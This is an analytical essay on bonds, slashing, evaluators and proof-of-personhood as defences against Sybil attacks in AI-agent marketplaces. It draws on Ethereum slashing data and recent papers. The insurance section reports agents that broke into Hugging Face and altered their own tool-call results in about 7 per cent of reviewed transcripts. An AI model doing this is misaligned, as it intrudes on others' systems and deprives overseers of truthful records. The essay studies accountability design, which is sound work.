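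The reasoning is that a lone fault is probably an accident, while many at once could be an attack. The formula uses the amount staked rather than the number of validators, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading its stake over more of them.

The first penalty was 0.25 ETH when staking began, then 0.5 and later 1 ETH, according to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*. The Pectra upgrade of May 2025 cut it to 0.008 ETH and let a single validator hold up to 2,048 ETH. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* had argued that high penalties would discourage operators from merging their validators into larger ones. A validator of the maximum size would still lose 0.5 ETH at once, according to Chorus One's *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade*.

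Rated's *Slashings* had counted 573 slashed validators in 151 separate events by June 2026, on a network with about a million validators. Three companies (Kraken, Bitcoin Suisse and Ankr) ran 257 of the slashed validators, and people who stake on their own ran 227. The largest event involved 77 validators. Under the present formula, an event of that size would add less than 0.01 ETH to each validator's penalty.

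Almost none of these operators seem to have been attackers. In January 2026, eth2book attributed all but one known case to operators running the same key on two machines, perhaps as a backup. The exception was a validator who attacked a relay, a service that passes blocks to validators. On 10 September 2025, the network slashed about 40 validators, most connected to Ankr. AMBCrypto blamed operators' mistakes, including duplicate set-ups left over from a migration.

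CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reported that one of these validators lost 0.3 ETH, about 1,300 dollars. That loss is about five times what the rules imply for a 32-ETH deposit, so it may not be typical of the group.

Attacks may be absent because the penalties deter them or because few people are interested in attacking. Honest operators paid nearly all the recorded penalties. The record also gives little support for using penalties of the same scale on AI agents, because an isolated fault costs a 32-ETH validator about 250 dollars, or 0.2 per cent of its deposit, while the seller of market reports made 2,000 dollars from one abandoned name.

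### A fault that reveals the key

*AetherWeave* (Alpturer, Doumanidis and Zohar, 2026) applies the same kind of proof to peer discovery, in which computers on a network find each other's addresses. These computers, called nodes, answer each other's requests for addresses, and an attacker could overwhelm them with requests. Each node therefore posts a stake and may contact only a limited number of others per round, 400 in a network of 10,000 nodes with the suggested settings.

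A node has to list everyone it will contact in a round, and every request carries a short fingerprint $c$ of that list. Recipients check that they are on the list. The request also carries the number

$$y = a\,c + k,$$

where $k$ is the secret key that can burn the node's stake and $a$ is another secret that changes every round. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, confirms that the node calculated $y$ correctly.

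Suppose $a = 7$, $k = 20$ and the list's fingerprint is 3, so $y = 41$. One equation isn't enough to work out both $a$ and $k$, and the real numbers are far too large to guess. To contact more than 400 nodes, the sender needs a second list. If that list's fingerprint is 5, then $y = 55$. Anyone who sees both values and fingerprints can calculate $a = (55 - 41)/(5 - 3) = 7$ and then $k = 41 - 21 = 20$, and use the key to burn the stake.

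Until then, nobody can tell which deposit belongs to which node, so honest operators stay anonymous. Alpturer and colleagues prove that an attacker has a negligible chance of recovering the key of a node that stays within the limit. In their simulations, honest nodes caught almost every sender who exceeded it within one round. The proof doesn't cover an operator who runs one key on two machines, though, because the machines would probably produce different lists and expose the key. A node that refuses to answer requests also keeps its stake, because refusing produces no contradictory messages.

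An agent market could use such proofs for some promises. If an agent sells the same exclusive licence to two buyers, the two signed contracts show the fraud. A bad translation leaves no such proof, because the agent has signed nothing that contradicts it.

### When confiscation makes an attack expensive

The evidence also has to arrive before the attacker withdraws its stake. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) studies attackers who make honest participants in a blockchain accept conflicting records, for example to spend the same money twice. It examines when the blockchain can take such an attacker's money without harming anyone else.

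Bitcoin has no stakes to forfeit. If someone with most of the computing power attacked it, users could switch to a different puzzle, but that would make honest miners' specialised machines worthless along with the attacker's. A network that holds stakes can in principle take only the attacker's, but whether it can in practice depends on how reliably honest participants communicate.

| Conditions | Attacker's share of the stake at which no protocol can guarantee targeted punishment |
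|---|---|
| Messages arrive in time, but honest participants may be offline | One half |
| Honest participants are always online, but messages can take arbitrarily long | One third |
| Honest participants are always online and delays have a known limit | Two thirds |

Two groups with equal stakes can illustrate the first row. One group stops talking to the other, writes its own version of the records and publishes it later. Someone who joins afterwards sees two conflicting histories and can't tell which group hid its messages. Any rule that confiscated the guilty group's stake would therefore confiscate the honest group's stake if the roles were reversed.

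If messages can be delayed without limit, an attacker with a third of the stake can get two honest groups to confirm different transactions before the groups hear from each other. By the time the groups compare records, the attacker may have sold its stake and left.

Budish and colleagues show that a protocol with slashing can work under the third set of conditions. An attacker with less than one third of the stake can't create conflicting records. One with between one third and two thirds can, but honest participants receive a "certificate of guilt" in time to confiscate the stake. The network has to delay withdrawals for longer than honest participants need to reach each other in an emergency, perhaps days or weeks. This gives a reason for Ethereum's long waiting period before validators can withdraw. The theorems cover only this offence, whose proof is always a set of conflicting signed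 votes.

### Promises that software can check

Agents do most of their damage through tool calls, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, and the surrounding software can record these calls. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company that provides an agent can back specific promises with money. Each promise must be a rule that a program can check, such as "never send money to account 183509". A rule against paying people the user dislikes wouldn't qualify.

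The company deposits a reserve in a blockchain contract and fixes a payout for each promise. Recording software logs every tool call and regularly publishes a hash of the log, so nobody can change old entries unnoticed. If a user believes the agent broke a promise, they post a bond and file a claim. The company then has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, which checks whether the agent broke the promise. If the agent broke it, or the company doesn't produce a log that matches the published hashes, the user gets the payout and the bond back. Otherwise the company receives the bond.

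The logs matter because agents can falsify their own accounts of what they did. Hua and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which investigated OpenAI agents that broke into the platform Hugging Face in 2026. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR reviewed, agents had altered the results of their tool calls.

Across three sets of test tasks, the checks caught at least one violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained any. Many of the missed cases depended on information that appeared only in conversation, such as whether the user had agreed to a purchase. When Hua and colleagues changed the agents' software to record such decisions in a fixed format, the share rose to 79.8 per cent. This partly answers the objection that agent misconduct is too vague to prove, since designers can build agents in a way that makes some of it provable.

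The checks also wrongly flagged 7.4 per cent of the runs that had no violations. Suppose an agent company handles 1,000 jobs and breaks a promise in 20 of them. At these rates, the checks would flag 16 of the 20 bad jobs and about 73 of the 980 good ones. If users claimed for every flagged job, more than four-fifths of the payouts would be undeserved. The checks may make fewer errors in ordinary work than in tests designed to tempt agents into mistakes, but bad jobs would probably be rarer too.

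Users can also trick an agent into breaking a promise and then claim the money. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should keep its promises whatever a user types. In their example, the reserve is 1 ETH and each payout is 0.1 ETH, so someone who found a reliable trick could empty the reserve in ten sessions. Customers with genuine claims would then have to wait until the company added more money.

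More basically, the design works only if the company installs the recording software correctly and routes every action through it. Hua and colleagues exclude from their analysis operators who tamper with the software or pass work to an agent without it. The design therefore works better for a company that wants to compensate customers for mistakes than against a dishonest operator with a thousand agents, who has a strong incentive to tamper.

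### A judge named in advance

For questions of quality, the parties can agree on a judge before the work begins. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for this on Ethereum. A client locks the payment in a contract and names an evaluator, and the agent delivers a reference to its work. The evaluator releases the payment or returns it to the client. The evaluator can be a person, another agent, a program or even the client. If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

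The draft provides no way to appeal an evaluator's decision. It warns that a malicious evaluator can decide arbitrarily, and recommends reputation or staking for high-value jobs. The basic contract also takes no stake from the agent, so an agent that delivers worthless work loses only the payment. An agent that delivers good work can lose the payment too if the client is the evaluator and rejects the work.

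The sample code gives a paid evaluator another reason to be biased, because it pays the fee only when the evaluator approves the work. With a 2 per cent fee, the evaluator earns 20 dollars for approving a 1,000-dollar job and nothing for rejecting it. Paying the same fee for either decision would remove this incentive.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes how an agent could bribe its evaluator, or how one operator could run both the agent and the evaluator. An operator could also register many evaluators to increase the chance that one of them is selected. The survey's remedies include requiring evaluators to post their own stakes and drawing committee members at random.

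In the forum thread *ERC-8183*, a developer proposed a similar combination of evaluator stakes and random assignment, with each evaluator's chance of selection proportional to its stake. Under that rule, an operator with 30 per cent of all evaluator stake would judge its own agent's work three times in ten. If three evaluators drawn this way decided by majority, the operator would control the result about 22 per cent of the time.

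Requiring the evaluator to post a stake also raises the question of who decides when that stake is forfeited. A bribed evaluator who approves bad work leaves the same signature as an honest one who liked it, so someone else has to judge whether the evaluator acted honestly. Misconduct is easy to prove if an evaluator signs two opposite verdicts on the same job, but a bribed evaluator has no need to do that.

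Honest evaluators disagree too. A developer in the same thread tested an evaluator that consults three AI models. Two approved the work and one found insufficient evidence. The evaluator rejected the work because its threshold required more agreement. Suppose each model wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good work and wrongly approves 20 per cent of bad work, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for approval | Good work rejected | Bad work approved |
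|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 27% | 1% |
| Two of three must approve | 3% | 10% |

The threshold determines whether more of the mistakes harm clients or agents. If the models tend to make the same errors, as AgentCity's checkers might, adding a second and third model helps less than the table suggests.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose an AI judge for much more serious cases. An agent would deposit a bond before accepting a high-consequence task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to an insurance pool or to whoever suffered the harm. They add that AI judges would need protection against manipulation, and that independent bodies should provide the judges and test them strictly.

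An agent might delete a customer's database because its operator wanted to harm the customer, because it ignored an obvious warning, or because the instructions were ambiguous. The tool calls may look identical in all three cases. One option is to ignore motive and make the agent liable for any prohibited action, as Hua and colleagues do. This makes the overseer's task easier, but honest operators also pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

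Tomašev and colleagues require every agent to have a verified legal owner before it can enter the market, rather than relying on the bond to make identities expensive. An operator therefore can't escape a finding of negligence by registering a new key.

Reid and colleagues recommend that parties write down what counts as acceptable conduct, which can reduce disputes about negligence. For high-value deals, they also suggest naming arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods. They point out that such procedures work only at human speed. Human review would also cost too much for most of today's small jobs, since the 70 cents received by the median paid agent on Base wouldn't pay for a few minutes of an arbitrator's time.

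### Challenges, counter-bonds and juries

A market can reduce the work of judging by reviewing only disputed jobs. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), an agent posts a stake before it starts, and the contract treats the work as successful unless the client objects within a set period. The client has to post a matching bond to object. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides what happens to the money.

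The client's bond discourages frivolous complaints, but it can also discourage justified ones. Let $q$ be the client's chance of winning, $W$ what it receives if it wins, $b$ the bond it loses otherwise, and $c$ the cost of preparing the case. Complaining pays only if

$$qW - (1-q)\,b > c.$$

Suppose an agent stakes 400 dollars on a 100-dollar job, and a client must put up the same amount to claim the stake but would recover only its 100 dollars. Even with an 80 per cent chance of winning, the client's expected gain and expected loss are both 80 dollars, so it has no financial reason to make a claim. The larger the stake needed for deterrence, the less often anyone will risk claiming it. An agent could exploit this by posting a stake that its clients can't afford to match.

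Giving the client the agent's 400 dollars would solve this problem, because the client could then expect to gain from complaining, before costs, if its chance of winning was better than even. But it would also tempt clients to dispute good work whenever they thought the panel might make a mistake. A smaller bond for the client has a similar drawback.

Under the scheme that *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes, a fault that the client discovers after the period ends lowers the agent's reputation but doesn't affect its stake. An operator who can cheaply replace the agent's identity has little to fear from a lower reputation.

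The panel could also be everyone who holds the network's tokens, with votes in proportion to holdings. Extra accounts then bring no extra votes, but a rich party can buy the verdict. Suppose a dispute concerns 5 million dollars, and the holders who usually vote have tokens worth 3 million. A party could buy slightly more than 3 million dollars' worth, outvote everyone else and sell the tokens afterwards. If it lost 10 per cent on the resale, the verdict would cost about 300,000 dollars. Borrowing the tokens might be even cheaper.

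A market can lock jurors' tokens for some time after the vote, so that someone who buys tokens to win the vote also risks a fall in their price. It can also confiscate the tokens of jurors who vote against the majority, much like the rule for auditors in *TRUST*. But confiscation may help the buyer, because other jurors who expect the buyer to win have a reason to vote the same way.

### Who pays for wrongful forfeiture

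The calculation for AgentCity showed that mistaken penalties can cost honest agents more than locking up the stake does. They harm small operators most, because an operator with one agent can lose its entire stake to a single mistaken verdict.

Ethereum limits the damage by keeping the penalty for isolated faults tiny. Benjamin Edgington, who wrote eth2book, thought the old initial penalty of up to 1 ETH only punished small stakers for configuration mistakes, and argued for abolishing it. An agent market can't copy this directly, because cheating one customer is also an isolated fault, and a tiny penalty won't deter it.

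The larger penalty for simultaneous faults is more promising against mass-created agents. If a market based each penalty on the total stake behind similar frauds in the same month, an operator whose thousand agents cheated together would lose a large share of each stake, even if nobody knew that the agents had the same owner. The operator could respond by spreading the frauds over a longer period. Honest agents would also be at risk if they ran on the same language model and failed in the same way after an update. Ethereum's validators face a similar risk if they all run the same software, which gives them a reason to use different programs. Agent operators could use different models, but only if several are good enough for the job.

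## Whether wealthy developers or large numbers of cheap agents can pay the price

A market that enforces every forfeiture correctly may still face operators who can afford to lose the money. Wealth doesn't help an operator that cheats for profit if each identity costs more than it earns, because creating more identities only increases the loss. But an operator that wants to ruin a rival marketplace or swing a vote may accept the loss, and a rich one can afford a larger attack.

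Profit-seekers also need some cash to start, but a profitable attack can fund its own growth, so a small budget slows it down without stopping it. An operator with 1,000 dollars can post ten 100-dollar bonds. If each identity makes a profit of 20 dollars a month and the operator reinvests everything, it has 10,000 identities after a little over three years, provided the later ones earn as much as the early ones.

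### What a million identities cost

With a 100-dollar entry fee, a million identities cost 100 million dollars. A 100-dollar bond ties up the same amount, but an operator that gets every bond back after a month loses only the return it could have earned on that money, about 420,000 dollars at 5 per cent a year.

Some AI developers could easily afford such sums. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed 65 billion dollars by the end of July. Amazon plans 220 billion dollars of capital spending this year, according to Fortune (2026) in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, which is about 100 million dollars every four hours. These figures only indicate scale. Revenue isn't spare cash, and nothing suggests that either company plans to buy identities in bulk.

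| Charge for a million identities | Money needed up front | Final cost | Time to take in the final cost at $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 fee | $100 million | $100 million | 13.5 hours |
| $100 bond, returned after a month | $100 million | $0.42 million | 3 minutes |
| $100 bond, returned after a year | $100 million | $5 million | 40 minutes |
| $100 bond, forfeited after a month | $100 million | $100.4 million | 13.5 hours |

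Running the agents may cost more than the bonds. At Xu's price of a tenth of a cent per model call, running a million agents at 100 calls per agent per day costs 3 million dollars a month, about seven times the forgone return on the bonds. But identities that only vote or leave an occasional review need far fewer calls, and a developer that runs its own models may pay less than the market price.

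The same charges are very large for a small honest operator. The median paid agent on Base received 70 cents in about 14 weeks, and would need 38 years at that rate to earn back a 100-dollar fee. A bond is less of a burden, but the agent has to keep it posted for as long as it works. The forgone return over 14 weeks is 1.34 dollars, almost twice the agent's revenue.

Poorer operators may also pay more to fund each bond. A company that posts a 100-dollar bond from cash that would otherwise earn 5 per cent a year gives up 42 cents a month, while an operator who has to borrow the 100 dollars at 25 per cent a year pays 2.08 dollars a month, five times as much.

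### Using the same bond again

An operator that doesn't need all its identities at once can get by with much less than 100 million dollars. If it has $W$ dollars, and each bond is $B$ with a lock-up of $T$ years, it can hold $W/B$ identities at a time and go through

$$\frac{W}{B\,T}$$

of them in a year. One million dollars in 100-dollar bonds with a 30-day lock-up supports 10,000 identities at once and about 120,000 over the year. The forgone return is 50,000 dollars, or 41 cents per identity. The same number of 100-dollar entry fees would cost 12 million dollars.

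This only works while the bonds come back. If the market catches a share $p$ of the identities before their bonds are due and keeps the whole bond each time, the earlier formula for bonds gives an average cost of $pB + B\,r\,T$ per identity. With the same million dollars, the operator can then expect:

| Share of identities caught in time | Average cost per identity | Identities used before the bonds run out |
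|---|---|---|
| None | $0.41 | No limit |
| 1% | $1.41 | 1,000,000 |
| 10% | $10.41 | 100,000 |
| 50% | $50.41 | 20,000 |
| All | $100.41 | 10,000 |

If a market catches one cheat in ten, a 100-dollar bond deters cheating about as well as a 10-dollar fee. Honest operators who can raise the money still prefer the bond because they get it back.

A longer lock-up limits how often an operator can reuse the same money. If the operator has to wait a year for each bond, its million dollars supports 10,000 identities a year instead of 120,000, and each costs 5 dollars in forgone returns even if nobody catches it. Customers also have more time to discover a fraud. That may matter more than the forgone returns, since raising the share of identities caught from 1 to 10 per cent adds 9 dollars to the average cost. But an honest operator who closes an agent also has to wait a year for its money.

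### Splitting, pooling and buying votes

An operator can also choose how to divide its money between identities. Suppose 10,000 honest identities vote on disputes and have staked 50 million dollars in total. If every identity has one vote and the minimum stake is 100 dollars, an operator can get a majority by registering 10,001 identities and staking just over 1 million dollars. If votes are proportional to stake, splitting its money among more identities gains it no votes, and it must stake just over 50 million dollars to get a majority.

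Stake-weighted voting makes the attack 50 times as expensive, but it also lets a rich operator win a majority openly under a single name. If the operator gets its 50 million dollar stake back after a month, the majority has cost it about 208,000 dollars in forgone returns, plus any fall in the stake's value.

*Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (Kwon, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studied whether a better reward rule could prevent this concentration of power. In its model, participants use computing power or stakes to run nodes, the computers that maintain a blockchain. Each participant can run one node, split its resources between several, or pool them with others', and chooses whichever option pays best.

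A rule that favours small nodes seems attractive. If rewards grow with the square root of a node's resources, a node with 100 times as much earns only ten times as much. But its owner can then split it into 100 small nodes and earn 100 times as much after all. A rule that favours large nodes has the opposite effect, because small participants gain by pooling. The relative rewards for 100 units of resources are:

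| Reward per node | One node with 100 units | 100 nodes with one unit each | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every node | 1 | 100 | Splitting |
| Square root of resources | 10 | 100 | Splitting |
| Proportional to resources | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| Square of resources | 10,000 | 100 | Pooling |

Kwon and colleagues proved that, if every node is to make a profit, only proportional profits remove the incentives both to split and to merge nodes. They also considered reducing all rewards as the number of nodes grows, which discourages rich participants from splitting but gives everyone a reason to merge their nodes.

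Proportional profits do not close the gap between rich and poor, because everyone's resources grow at the same rate on average. A poor participant can catch up only by luck, like a gambler trying to turn 1 dollar into 10,000 with fair bets. In one of Kwon and colleagues' calculations, a participant who starts with a ten-thousandth of the richest one's resources has less than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever catching up. The gap was even wider in a Bitcoin mining pool they examined, where the median miner had less than a fifteen-thousandth of the largest miner's computing power.

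The solution would be what Kwon and colleagues call a Sybil cost, the extra amount that one participant pays to run several nodes compared with what different people would pay to run one each. An entry fee doesn't qualify, because a thousand identities at 100 dollars each cost 100,000 dollars whether one operator buys them all or a thousand operators buy one each. Kwon and colleagues reject a registration puzzle for the same reason. To charge more for an operator's second identity, someone has to know that it is the second, and they knew of no way to establish that without a trusted party that checks who people are.

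A flat charge can increase concentration. Suppose a network pays 1 cent a month per dollar staked and charges 12 dollars a month per identity. An operator with 1,000 dollars staked earns 10 dollars and loses 2 after the charge, while one with 100,000 dollars earns 1,000 and keeps 988. Two operators with 1,000 dollars each would make a joint profit of 8 dollars if they shared one identity, so the charge encourages small operators to pool their stakes under someone else's control.

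The theorem is about sharing power evenly in a blockchain, and most agent markets don't need power to be shared that evenly. A buyer of translations doesn't care whether one company runs a tenth of all translators, as long as they do good work and the buyer doesn't mistake them for independent firms. But the result applies almost directly to votes, juries and competing quotes. A flat price can reduce the number of identities, but it can't ensure that the remaining ones belong to different operators.

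### One stake behind several services

Some networks let operators use one stake to back their promises to several services at once, which is called restaking. This saves honest operators money, but the same dollar then has to deter cheating in several places. Suppose a 1,000-dollar stake backs an agent's work for five services, and the agent could steal 300 dollars from each. The stake is more than three times what any one service could lose, but an operator that cheats all five at once gains 1,500 dollars and loses only the 1,000-dollar stake.

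Attackers are harder to deter when they can split their stake between identities. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) gives the example of an attacker with 200 ETH who needs only 100 ETH to carry out an attack. If the attacker uses a single identity, the network can confiscate all 200 ETH. If it divides the stake equally between two identities and attacks with one, it loses at most 100 ETH.

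A network could respond by confiscating only as much as the attack needed, so that an attacker gains nothing by holding money back. Suppose an attack needs 100 ETH and the attacker uses 150. Under one possible rule, the network confiscates the part of each identity's stake that the attack needed, given what the others contributed. A single identity would lose 100 ETH. If the attacker uses two identities with 75 ETH each, either needs only 25 from the other to reach 100, so each loses 25 and the total penalty falls from 100 ETH to 50.

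Another rule takes the same fraction of the stake from every attacking identity, so splitting the stake no longer reduces the penalty. In this example the fraction is two thirds, and the attacker loses 100 ETH with one identity or 50 ETH from each of two. But an operator attacking several services that offer different profits can sometimes still gain by keeping part of its stake in an identity that doesn't attack.

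Chitra and colleagues prove that no confiscation rule with three reasonable properties can remove both kinds of gain in every situation. The properties are that splitting a stake between identities that behave identically does not change the total penalty, that the attackers' remaining stake is no larger than the attack required, and that no attacker receives money or loses more than it staked. The abstract says that "no slashing mechanism" can prevent both, which is broader than the theorem, since a rule without these properties might do better.

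They add that approving identities in advance doesn't avoid the result, because an operator can also split its stake between approved identities. They suggest reducing the gain from holding stake back, for example through penalties that change with circumstances.

Chitra and colleagues show that splitting a stake among several identities can also raise the chance that at least one of them succeeds in an attack. This can happen when some services require a larger stake to attack than others, because the operator can give each identity an amount that suits its target. If all services are equally hard to attack, splitting the stake only makes each attempt weaker.

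An agent marketplace can avoid much of the problem by refusing bonds that already back work elsewhere. An operator could still cheat with one agent without risking the other agents' bonds, but this does little harm if each bond covers everything its agent could steal.

### When a price works against any budget

A market can make profit-seeking attacks lose money at any scale if it limits what each identity can take and requires a larger bond, forfeited for theft. Suppose a new agent can hold at most 20 dollars of prepaid, unfinished orders and has to post a 25-dollar bond, which the market holds long enough for customers to report every theft. An operator with a million such agents can steal 20 million dollars but then forfeits 25 million, for a net loss of 5 million. With ten million agents, the operator loses 50 million.

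The forfeited bonds are also enough to repay every customer, so even an operator that doesn't care about the money can't make them pay for its attack, although customers still lose time.

The bond can rise as an agent gets more business, as under Gatta and colleagues' rule. An agent with 2,000 dollars of open orders would post 2,500 dollars, while a small honest operator could still start with a 25-dollar bond, at a cost of about 10 cents a month.

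The collapse of domain tasting after a 20-cent charge supports this case, since a bigger budget wouldn't have made the names any more valuable.

The scheme depends heavily on detection. With a 25-dollar bond and a 20-dollar limit, the market has to catch at least 80 per cent of thefts in time. If it catches only half, the bond has to be more than 40 dollars. The limit also has to cover everything an identity can do, including posting fake reviews. A bond for sellers wouldn't prevent those on the ERC-8004 registries.

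### How operators can still pay

An operator with many cheap agents can act like a wealthy one by pooling their earnings. Suppose each agent makes a profit of 5 cents a day. A single agent would need five and a half years to save 100 dollars for another identity, but 10,000 agents together earn that much in under five hours. In a year they could pay for 1,825 new identities. The operator can also use the pooled money to replace the bonds of agents that get caught, so losing a bond doesn't stop an agent from operating.

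An operator doesn't have to own the money it stakes either. Kwon and colleagues measure a participant's power by the resources of all the nodes it runs, because the head of a mining pool controls computing power that belongs to its members. If other people lend an agent operator their stakes for a share of its earnings, they may bear most of the loss when it cheats. A market can require part of each bond to be the operator's own money, but borrowed money is hard to detect.

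Borrowing 100 million dollars for a month at 8 per cent a year costs about 670,000 dollars. Most lenders would demand collateral because the borrower may forfeit all the money, so large loans mainly help operators that are already rich. A long lock-up at least rules out loans due within hours or days.

The bond and limit in the earlier example would also not stop an operator that mainly wants to discredit a marketplace. If it used 100,000 agents to take orders and deliver nothing, it would forfeit $2.5 million, which a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in every 20 minutes. Customers would get their money back but might not return, and honest newcomers would lose the trust they depend on.

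A company with a public name has reasons besides the price to avoid an attack on this scale. The attack leaves payment records, and employees may talk about it. If it became public, lawsuits and lost customers could cost the company far more than the bonds. An anonymous operator with the same money faces less of this risk, so removing anonymity may deter a wealthy developer better than raising the price.

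A price high enough to hurt a wealthy developer would shut almost everyone else out of the market, as in Friedman and Resnick's example of rich and poor players. For 100,000 identities to cost even 1 per cent of 65 billion dollars, each would have to cost 6,500 dollars.

### Sponsors who post the bond

A sponsor or insurer could post the bond for an honest operator that can't afford it. Suppose honest agents accidentally forfeit a 100-dollar bond in 2 per cent of months. The sponsor must then charge 2 dollars a month for expected losses and 42 cents for the use of the money, plus something for its own work. An agent with steady orders could afford this charge, although it is about ten times what the median paid agent on Base earns in a month.

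But a cheat can buy the same cover. If a tenth of the applicants are cheats who always forfeit, and the sponsor can't tell who they are, it has to charge everyone about 12.20 dollars. A cheat then risks 12.20 dollars instead of 100, and the sponsor pays the rest. Honest operators pay five times the fair price. As they leave, the share of cheats grows and the premium has to rise again.

To avoid this, the sponsor has to know its customers well enough to refuse bad ones or recover its losses from them. The sponsor, with its own money at risk, checks identities so that the marketplace doesn't have to. It can also see how many agents each customer has and charge more for every additional one. This is the kind of Sybil cost that Kwon and colleagues said an anonymous system couldn't impose. An operator could still divide its agents among ten sponsors, unless the sponsors share their lists.

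A wealthy developer could also set up its own sponsor. If that sponsor posts the full bond for every agent, the developer still risks its own money. But if a market lets sponsors keep a smaller reserve, on the assumption that only a few agents will fail at a time, the same money can back too many guarantees, as with restaking. With a reserve of 1 million dollars, the developer's sponsor might guarantee 100 dollars for each of 100,000 agents, or 10 million dollars in total. If every agent then stole 50 dollars, the developer would gain 5 million dollars and lose only 1 million.

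### A limit for each verified person

A limit on what each person can get works even when the operator is rich. World, an identity project co-founded by Sam Altman, released a test version of such a system for AI agents, called AgentKit, in 2026. According to The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity launches AgentKit for AI agents*, people prove that they are unique by having a device called the Orb scan their iris, and can then register agents under the resulting World ID. A website can confirm that a real, distinct person has authorised the agent, but, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, it doesn't receive that person's identity.

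AgentKit extends x402, a protocol from Coinbase and Cloudflare that lets agents make small payments to websites. U.Today's *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents* explains that payments alone weren't enough because one operator can run many agents that all pay. Websites can therefore ask for a payment, proof that a person is behind the agent, or both. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* reported that World also pointed to Moltbook, where World said a few people had used many agents to promote tokens and distort engagement figures.

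The search service Exa uses AgentKit to limit free trials. According to Exa's *World AgentKit*, Exa first sends an agent without an account a payment request containing a challenge. The agent signs the challenge with its registered wallet. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet in a public register, which returns an anonymous number for the person behind it. If that person still has free requests left, the agent gets results without paying.

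Each person gets 100 free searches and 100 free page retrievals a month, shared between all their agents. An operator with 10,000 agents therefore gets 200 free requests a month, rather than the 2 million it would get if each agent had its own allowance. The limit covers only free requests, so a rich operator can buy as many more as it likes. This suits a search service, which gets paid for the extra requests, but a market that sold extra votes in the same way would still let a rich operator buy as many votes as it wanted.

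A limit per person also helps against whitewashing. The Paypers mentions that websites can block users they think are acting in bad faith. If a website blocks the person's number instead of the wallet, the person can't get around the block by registering another agent. But the register appears to return the same number to every website that looks up a wallet, so websites could compare records and track one person's agents. Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers avoided this by giving each person a separate name for each arena.

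Operators can pay other people to register agents for them, as the hidden pools on Idena did. If a free request is worth 1 cent, a World ID is worth at most 2 dollars a month to an operator at Exa, which leaves little to pay the ID's owner. The same ID would be worth much more if it gave a vote in a million-dollar dispute. A developer with 5,000 employees could ask them all to lend their World IDs and collect a million free requests a month. But 5,000 people would then know about the scheme, a risk the developer avoids when it buys identities from a registry.

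Renting a million World IDs at 10 dollars each would cost 10 million dollars, a tenth of the cost of a million 100-dollar fees. Finding a million people willing to rent out their IDs may be harder than raising the money. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that World had struggled to get ordinary internet users to sign up. Low sign-up makes IDs harder to rent, but a market that required one would also turn away most honest operators, including people who don't want a company to scan their eyes.

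World has since tried to reach more people. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI* reports that individuals can now connect agents such as Claude Code and Codex to their World ID. In October 2026, World added agent verification to a set of tools for banks (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). Both reports describe what the products are meant to do, but don't measure how much abuse they prevent.

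A market could limit how many new agents each person runs and also require a bond for each agent. Suppose each verified person may run five new agents, each with up to 20 dollars of open orders and a 25-dollar bond. An operator that wanted to put 20 million dollars of customers' money at risk would then need 200,000 verified people as well as 25 million dollars in bonds. An honest company that needed more than five new agents could give its legal name instead, and the market could hold it responsible for all of them.
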